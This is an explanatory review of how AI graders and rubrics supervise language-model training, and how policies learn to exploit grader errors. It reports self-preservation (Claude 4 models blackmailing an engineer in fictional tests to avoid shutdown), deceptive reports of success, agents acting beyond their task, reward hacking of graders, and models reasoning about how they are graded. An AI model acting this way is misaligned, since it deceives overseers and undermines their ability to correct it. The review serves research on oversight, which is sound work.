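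The small grader and the policy were not quite the same model in that experiment, since only the policy had practised summarising. For helpful dialogue, the researchers used exactly the same model as grader and as starting policy. They also dropped the reward model. The grader rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the ten ratings weighted by the probability it gave each one:

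s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), summed over i from 1 to 10

A grader evenly split between 6 and 8 would produce a score of 7, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Raters preferred the trained model to the version it was trained from 66% of the time.

These results show that a grader can improve a policy without being stronger than it, at least on tasks like these. They are much weaker evidence about oversight, because people can judge summaries unaided and the grader was measured against their choices. The large grader matched those choices 78% of the time, which is higher than the 73–77% agreement between human annotators on the same kind of summaries. But the researchers had kept only the pairs on which the original annotator was confident, and those are presumably easier.

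The result on harmless dialogue is harder to dismiss. Human raters found the model trained on AI labels harmless more often than the one trained on human labels, so the AI labels were not just a cheaper imitation of the human ones. Some of the gap could reflect different standards, because the human labels came from an older Anthropic dataset and different people did the final rating. Either way, the raters could see for themselves which replies were harmless. Lee and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they thought trained human experts should remain the "gold standard".

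### From narrow rules to broad specifications

OpenAI first tried narrower rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that researchers write for human labellers. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a simplified instruction gives the top score of 7 to a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. It deducts a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 to a refusal that contains disallowed content. The method turns these rankings into a formula that scores a reply using only propositions about it, such as that it contains an apology. The formula supplies the safety part of the reward, and a reward model trained only for helpfulness supplies the rest.

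Such propositions are among the easiest things in an answer to check, and a person could quickly settle a dispute about one. This makes the grading reliable but limits it to faults that somebody anticipated.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in the same year, gives the company's written safety rules to the model being trained and teaches it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, likewise says that reasoning allows models to follow specific guidelines and policies.

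To reduce sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, OpenAI scored replies in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward in training. The GPT-5 card doesn't identify who or what assigned the score. It does name language models as the graders of disallowed content and factual errors in evaluation, which measures a model without training it.

The factuality grader comes closest to satisfying the fourth question. It could search the web, and people who independently checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors than the people did. That is an improvement on unaided human judgement, although people could confirm it by looking more closely, and it is the kind of gain Shlegeris's argument requires. However, OpenAI reports the result for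 a grader used to measure its models' accuracy. Grading is harder in training, where the policy learns whatever raises the score, and OpenAI warns in the card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on tasks it had made impossible, for instance by disabling the browsing tool that the model needed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. Even a weak grader can score these tasks, because the developer knows that any claim of success is false. In tests with broken browsing tools, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, against 61% for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

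More recently, both companies have moved towards broader principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the earlier one listed standalone principles. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

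The published accounts of the new Spec describe training only briefly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites Reuters in reporting that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that the company is exploring new training methods.

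Broad values make a grader's job harder. Two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a refusal contains an apology, but they may well disagree on whether an answer was faithful to what the user intended. When they disagree, there is no undisputed label to test the grader against. A specification that covers more situations therefore leaves more to the grader's judgement and makes that judgement harder to check.

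### Long agent runs

AI models now also work as agents, using software tools over many steps. A reply about a neighbour's wifi fits on half a page, but an agent may issue hundreds of commands, and the one that breaks a principle may look routine unless the reader knows what the user had authorised. The volume of work also makes human review difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a person needed an hour to review each task, reviewing them all would take about 27 years of full-time work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, and OpenAI attributes its better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning".

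In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki describes the two main methods of alignment training. One is to evaluate a model's actions, "usually by AI", against a preference model, a specification or a constitution, and to reward the model accordingly. The other is to build on what the model learned from text, for example by writing training documents that encourage good conduct. Pachocki calls AI evaluation a core part of how developers make modern assistants. He says it can be very effective in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalises from them.

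His example is a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people to gain access, but they took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

Pachocki's criticism is that even a perfect grader can only score what the policy does during training, so accurate scores don't help if no training task resembles the situation in which a deployed agent goes wrong. The usual sceptical criticism is that a grader can give a bad action a good score, which is the failure scalable oversight is meant to prevent.

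Anthropic has published detailed evidence of such a gap. In tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training was chat without tool use, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about AI. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, meaning the model before safety training.

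Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and used an AI judge to grade the model's conduct, selecting about 10,000 records in which it had not taken the unethical option. Training on these records lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting records by their scores from Anthropic's reward model was even less effective. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such a setting.

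That last result bears on the first-step view. The reward model had been used in chat training, but its grading did not carry over to agents, even though any person would have known that blackmail was wrong. If grading can fail to carry over from one kind of checkable work to another, developers have little reason to assume that it will carry over to work that nobody can check.

A different use of AI judgement worked much better. The researchers produced conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted a reply, checked it against the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. After training on these conversations, the model misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting and was also the main model in these training experiments, so the help did not come from a stronger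 supervisor. The procedure resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects answers instead of scoring them. Kutasov and colleagues think it works because the revised answers, unlike a pass mark, explain why one action is better than another.

The researchers could measure all this because they had planted the temptation themselves. As with OpenAI's disabled tools, they knew in advance what misconduct would look like and could recognise it without matching the model's abilities. But a planted test can mislead a developer who also trains on it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Opus 4.5 had the broader training and no practice on the test dilemmas.

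Anthropic reported in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution in the company's automated audit. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues had already cautioned that their tests cover a finite set of failures, and that developers still need a way to ensure that training rewards are consistent with the constitution.

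Planted tests are also less useful if the model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI counts this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. It now measures how often its models engage in "metagaming", its term for reasoning explicitly about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

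## Rubric grading of open-ended answers

A rubric can specify what a good answer to a particular medical question contains, which a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" can't do because it applies to any conversation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea of rubrics to educational measurement. They call a criterion "atomic" when it is a single yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides only whether an answer does something, not how well it does it.

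In rubric grading, somebody decides what a good answer must contain, which may take an expert. Somebody else then checks whether a given answer contains it, which usually takes only careful reading. Whether rubric grading extends human judgement depends mostly on who writes the rubric.

### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its training data. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

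A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq are worth 5 points each, and explaining why the first dose is only partial is worth 4. Showing the arithmetic, using the patient's data and interpreting the base deficit are worth less, and ignoring the danger of overcorrection loses 1 point. A grader can apply this list without knowing how to treat acidosis, because it only has to check, for example, whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq. That number already reflects the medical judgement, so if it were wrong, the grader would mark down correct answers.

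The marks then have to become one score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both desirable features and faults:

R = (sum of the weights of satisfied positive criteria + sum of the absolute weights of avoided negative criteria) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 and one fault with weight −4. The absolute weights add up to 14. An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If the grader wrongly credits the second criterion as well, the same answer scores 14/14, or 1.0. An answer that met all three criteria and avoided the fault would also score 1.0, so training would reward the two answers equally.

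Errors of this kind are common. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority verdict of three of the strongest models available to them. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, wrongly passed 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%. On the science criteria, it wrongly passed 19.8% and wrongly failed 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that anyone can run, wrongly passed about 5% in both fields. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, also concludes that rubric graders err mostly by accepting what they should reject. A policy that trains long enough against a lenient grader can learn to exploit it.

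### What Rubrics as Rewards tested

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote the science ones. Both models based their rubrics on the datasets' reference answers, which substituted for expert supervision. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

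The researchers compared two ways of combining the marks. In the explicit version, the grader marked each criterion separately and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so avoiding a fault added to the score, as in the formula above. In the implicit version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10.

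The implicit version did best. It improved the policy's results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, compared with a grader that gave a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Both graders gave a single overall score, so the benefit came from seeing the criteria rather than from adding up separate marks.

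GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain could reflect a policy that had learned what raises that grader's scores. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy had learned more than that.

A generic rubric, which applied criteria such as "response is concise" to every question, did worse than the question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues think generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and how answers to it usually go wrong.

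Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had besides the question and the policy's answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
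| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone helped by almost exactly the same amount, and a rubric written from the reference answer helped more than either. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer to work from, so the shortage seems to be of trustworthy answers, not of skill at writing criteria.

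### Why rubrics help weaker graders most

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the graders. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved for about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, made a deliberately damaged version of each, and checked whether graders rated the approved answer higher. Rubrics made graders of every size more accurate, and the smallest ones improved the most.

The pattern held in training. Across graders, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for policies trained without them. The largest improvement, 0.047, came with Qwen-7B-Instruct, a grader the same size as the policy, which went from the worst grader to nearly matching the larger ones.

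Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, offer a statistical reason why splitting up a judgement should help an unreliable grader. If the grader makes independent random errors on each criterion, they partly cancel when the marks are added. The variance of the total error falls by a factor of

M_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the rubric with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4 in absolute terms, this factor is 196/54, or about 3.6. Four equal weights would give the full factor of 4. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't apply to errors that all lean the same way, and graders that mostly err by accepting have that problem. The argument also can't explain the best result in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the grader never marked the criteria separately. A simpler explanation, which probably covers more of the cases,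 is that a small model may lack the knowledge of what a good answer to a medical question contains, and the rubric supplies it.

### Physicians' criteria and hidden sources

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 rubric criteria written by physicians. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A criterion may concern, for example, factual accuracy or whether the answer tells the user to get urgent care.

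OpenAI also had physicians mark model answers, so an AI grader's marks can be compared with theirs. The physicians gave 60,896 marks on 29,511 answers, using 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, which averages a score for the criteria that physicians marked as met and a score for those they marked as not met, so a grader can't do well by passing everything. Perfect agreement would be 1, and OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's search results, repeated the test on 3,000 of the answers and got 0.707.

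Physicians also often disagree with each other, so that figure is not as low as it looks. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, includes 52 cases that overlap with OpenAI's set. On these, agreement between AI graders and the original physicians was between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. In the Japanese version itself, two physicians who marked the same 911 items gave the same mark on only 75.6% of them, even though the items were yes-or-no criteria.

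The AI graders were slightly worse than a second physician would have been, which is good enough for much practical work. Being this close to a second physician also limits what further testing against physicians can show. If a grader disagrees with one physician on a criterion where another physician would disagree too, the marks alone don't show whether the grader was wrong. Graders differ most on such criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 graders ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where guessing would get 50%.

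A grader can also draw expertise from a text that the policy never sees. Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory started from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions about them and gave each question a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from the question alone. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, then graded the answer using the rubric and the original passage, and could give partial marks on each criterion. The researchers compare the grader to an examiner with an answer key.

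The policy's score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary supervised training on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. However, the same model graded both the training and the test, and Bhattarai and colleagues say they have not yet compared its marks with those of people or other graders. On tests with answer keys, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond and by 1 to 3 points on two sets of mathematics problems. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained policy did no better than chance. Some of its improvement there may have come from learning to settle on an answer in the required form.

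Access to the hidden passage gives the grader an advantage over the policy even if the grader is not a better model. A grader of modest ability can catch a false claim about an experiment if it has the description of the experiment. But the method needs a document that contains the answer, and none exists for research questions that nobody has answered.

### Rubrics written by models

Physicians are expensive, and most recent rubric training relies on criteria written by models. *RubricHub* presents the largest collection described here, with rubrics for about 110,000 questions in science, medicine, writing, chat and instruction following. Several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each drafted a rubric using a sample answer as a reference, and a model merged the drafts. A model then compared two of the best answers and added stricter criteria based on what made them exceptional.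 Medical and writing questions averaged more than 30 criteria. A program checks simple criteria, such as word counts, and a language model checks the rest.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in two stages. It first learned to imitate answers that had scored well on the rubrics, and was then trained with the rubric score as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the trained model scored 58.5% and GPT-5 scored 85.7%. Given its size and this gap, the trained model probably doesn't have more medical knowledge than GPT-5. It more likely learned to write the thorough answers that HealthBench's rubrics reward. That may well be useful to patients, but it is a narrower achievement than the HealthBench comparison suggests.

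Rubric quality made a large difference. When the researchers kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The choice of grader mattered less. Using reinforcement learning alone, they reached 66.2 with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and 60.3 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is half the size of the policy. Since the policy started at 22.8, training with the small grader achieved about 86% of the gain achieved with the larger one. But the small grader was applying criteria written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and other much stronger models. The supervision came from those models, so this is hardly a case of a weak supervisor overseeing a strong model.

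Even fairly weak models can write rubrics that help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy scored 31.9% on HealthBench with criteria that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without reference answers, and 34.2% with criteria from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini did the grading in that experiment.

Model-written rubrics give little weight to an answer's faults. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or to claims whose truth the grader had to check. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, that share was 22.5%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing what a good answer includes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics made no difference to the result, and they suspect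 that writing useful ones requires a person who knows how models tend to fail.

Another of their sample rubrics shows how errors get through. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. The model still wrote seven criteria, based mostly on its own idea of a good answer, and one of them gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" could modify solubility. A chemist reading the rubric would have questioned the word.

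### What developers have disclosed

The experiments above used small policies, none of which was a developer's leading product. Evidence about production training is thinner and comes mostly from developers' own descriptions.

The fullest account concerns Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. On the Kimi website, the company describes a "self-judging mechanism" for tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can check the result. K2 acts as its own critic, comparing its answers in pairs using three sets of rubrics: core rubrics that express the company's general values for its assistant, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of request.

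The grader and the policy are therefore the same model. Moonshot first taught K2 to judge by training it on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks that a program could check, such as maths and coding problems. Moonshot describes this as using verifiable rewards to better estimate non-verifiable ones. The hope is that training the critic where its judgements can be proved right or wrong also makes it better at judging essays.

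This applies the first-step view on a small scale, and it depends on the same assumption. A critic that has become better at spotting faulty proofs may have learned to read closely, which would help it judge a research report, but it may also have learned things that apply only to proofs. K2's good results can't show how much of the skill carries over, because many other parts of its training changed at the same time. Moonshot also used AI graders to select training data. K2's agents practised using software tools on tasks with rubrics, and the company kept only the runs that a grader judged successful.

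Other developers have used graders that are separate from the policy. When Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025, it had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the previous generation, score some answers against a reference answer. For V3.2, later that year, DeepSeek gave each general prompt its own rubric and used a language model to apply it. xAI said it used advanced reasoning models as reward models to judge Grok 4.1's style and helpfulness. Neither DeepSeek nor xAI named its grader in these descriptions, so it is unclear how strong the graders were relative to the policy.

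Before GPT-5 came out in 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, especially on a "universal verifier" that rates quality automatically. One commentator inferred from the coverage that a language model checked another model's answers by researching them in various sources, with more computing power and tools than that model had, but warned that the journalists might have misunderstood. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that it used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer, which is consistent with the reports but doesn't confirm them. If the inference is right, the grader relied on extra computing power and information instead of a rubric, and could in principle grade questions for which nobody had written one.

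### How far a rubric extends judgement

Physicians could have marked nearly any of the medical answers in these experiments, but not as many as training needs. One pass through the medical questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, with 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria per question, requires about 2.4 million marks. At ten seconds a mark, these would take a physician about 6,700 hours. Rubric grading is therefore progress on the problem as Shlegeris describes it, provided that the marks are about as good as a physician's would have been. On HealthBench, they come close.

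Under the 2022 definition, whether rubric grading is scalable oversight depends on whose judgement counts. A machine learning engineer can't tell whether 150 mEq of bicarbonate is a safe dose, but with a physician's rubric and a cheap grader, the same engineer can train a model on thousands of such questions. Experts come in only at the end of the experiments that Bowman and colleagues proposed, whereas rubric grading involves them at the beginning. This lets the engineer train a model on questions beyond their own expertise, up to the limits of the rubric author's knowledge. Beyond those limits, the rubric can do harm. If new evidence favoured a different dose for the acidosis patient, an answer that recommended it would lose 5 of the 23 points.

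In every case with a known set-up, the grader's advantage came from an outside source: a physician's criteria, a reference answer, a hidden passage or a stronger model's rubric. K2 had human-written criteria and its practice on checkable tasks. Each kind of help stops being available at a different point. A developer whose own model is the best in the world has no stronger model to write its rubrics, and experts may struggle to write them too. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo interviewed an expert who could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. The expert found this harder with GPT-5, and models have improved a great deal since. Someone who can't write a task that the model fails may still be able to say what a good answer contains, but the two skills are closely related.

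Not all of these graders were checked against human judgment. Physicians checked GPT-4.1's grading on HealthBench. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their standard agreed with human graders at a macro-F1 of about 0.79 to 0.81 on medical and science criteria, roughly as well as people agree with each other. Bhattarai and colleagues had no such check.

GPQA-Diamond comes closest to a test beyond the supervisor's reach, because its answers are known but most people outside the relevant science couldn't work them out. Rubric-trained policies improved on it, but it measures what the policy learned, which is only indirect evidence about whether the grader marked correctly. A direct test would use questions on which the rubric's author had made a mistake that someone else could identify. A grader that faithfully applied the rubric would repeat the mistake, so it could succeed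 only by overruling the author. Moonshot allows for something like this by letting K2 weigh most of its rubrics against its own prior judgement. The human criteria then no longer fix the standard, and anyone relying on the scores would have to know when K2 was right to depart from those criteria.

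## What happens when a model is trained hard against its grader

A grader that agrees with physicians on a fixed set of answers can still be a poor supervisor, because training changes the answers. After a few hundred steps, the policy writes more of whatever the grader has been rewarding, including what it rewards by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors. To see whether a policy is learning to do this, researchers have to score its answers throughout training with something other than the grader it is learning from.

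### A weak grader and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject they trained it twice and changed only the grader, using the error-prone GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

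Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The researchers then picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

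If the grader starts to credit criteria worth 20 points, and all three panel models reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the exploitation rate is 65%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, so the measure probably underestimates exploitation.

| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
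| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their exploitation rate in medicine under the weak grader again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of this rise could occur without the policy exploiting the grader. As a policy runs out of real improvements to make, mistaken credits become a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. HealthBench's physician-written criteria provide a separate check on the medical runs.

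| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Under the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of what it had gained, though it still finished well above where it started. (The paper's text gives 25%, but its scores work out to the lower figure.) GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only those marks would have seen no reason to stop.

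Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by cause and found three recurring errors. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the grader passed an answer that had only some of them. For example, if a criterion required a dose and the reason for it, the grader might pass an answer that gave just the dose. In 35%, the grader credited something not stated in the answer, often because it seemed to follow from the rest. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic or included a related idea but lacked the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

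### Correct marks for worse answers

Accurate marking doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained under the strong grader with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

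The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Because the rubrics gave so little weight to faults, a longer answer had more chances to earn points, and a false statement lowered the score only if a criterion covered it.

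The 78.4% figure probably overstates the damage. The models judging without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to factual errors, criteria that all count against long answers. No physicians made this comparison. On HealthBench questions, the panel preferred the original model on only about 57% of the questions where both kinds of comparison produced a winner, and the trained policy's score on the physicians' criteria had risen by nearly half. But all three panel models judged the trained policy less factually correct than the original, which is a serious fault in medical advice.

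### A small policy that fooled much stronger graders

The panel could recognise what GPT-4o-mini had missed, but in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which stronger graders were fooled too. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and reasoned in writing first. They then used the small graders to train policies and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' outputs.

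The graders that didn't reason failed at every size. Policies trained against them eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell, and using a larger grader only delayed this.

The reasoning graders seemed to have solved the problem, because GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose along with theirs. One of the policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%.

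The researchers then read more than 100 of the answers and found that the policy had learned to write in a way that consistently earned high scores without doing what the user had asked. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions specifically to catch this trick, but the model still missed it.

The result depended partly on the starting model, since two other policies did worse on Arena-Hard. Both strong graders that the policy fooled were OpenAI models, which may share weaknesses. Shared weaknesses may be a wider problem, though. In a school mathematics experiment described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies learned to get more answers past a grader without getting more of them right, and their errors also fooled graders from other model families.

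The small graders' accuracy before policy training did not predict how policies would exploit them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 85.9, and a 14-billion-parameter grader that didn't reason but had rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.7. Policies trained under the more accurate grader exploited it in ways that GPT-OSS-120B could detect, whereas the Llama policy's trick also worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

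### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases in advance, so it is hard to say when a policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. They used a 27-billion-parameter model to grade a 4-billion-parameter policy and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature:

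training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues tested each on medical questions and instruction-following tasks. They considered exploitation to have started once the training score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

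The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In medicine, it took 68 steps to exploit the bias toward blessings, 91 for the particular words and 460 for self-praise, and it never exploited the layout bias. It also never exploited the bias toward blessings in the instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature the grader favored early in training, probably because training reinforced that feature along with whatever made those answers good. A policy may therefore first exploit a bias that looks harmless because the favored feature is common in good work.

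Exploiting the grader could cancel out the benefit of training. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to keep changing what the grader rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They graded all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore earns points only on some steps, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well on most.

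GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers during training, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. With every criterion in use, an 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping half the criteria reduced this fall to 16.4 points. It also raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and by about 2 points in medicine. Dropping similar criteria together worked better still, because no near-duplicate of a dropped criterion remained to reward the same exploit.

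Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. It also made little difference to the best score a policy reached during training. In medicine, that score was 31.5% with half the criteria dropped and 31.2% without dropout. A developer could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the right point, but finding that point required Sonnet, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same amount of text.

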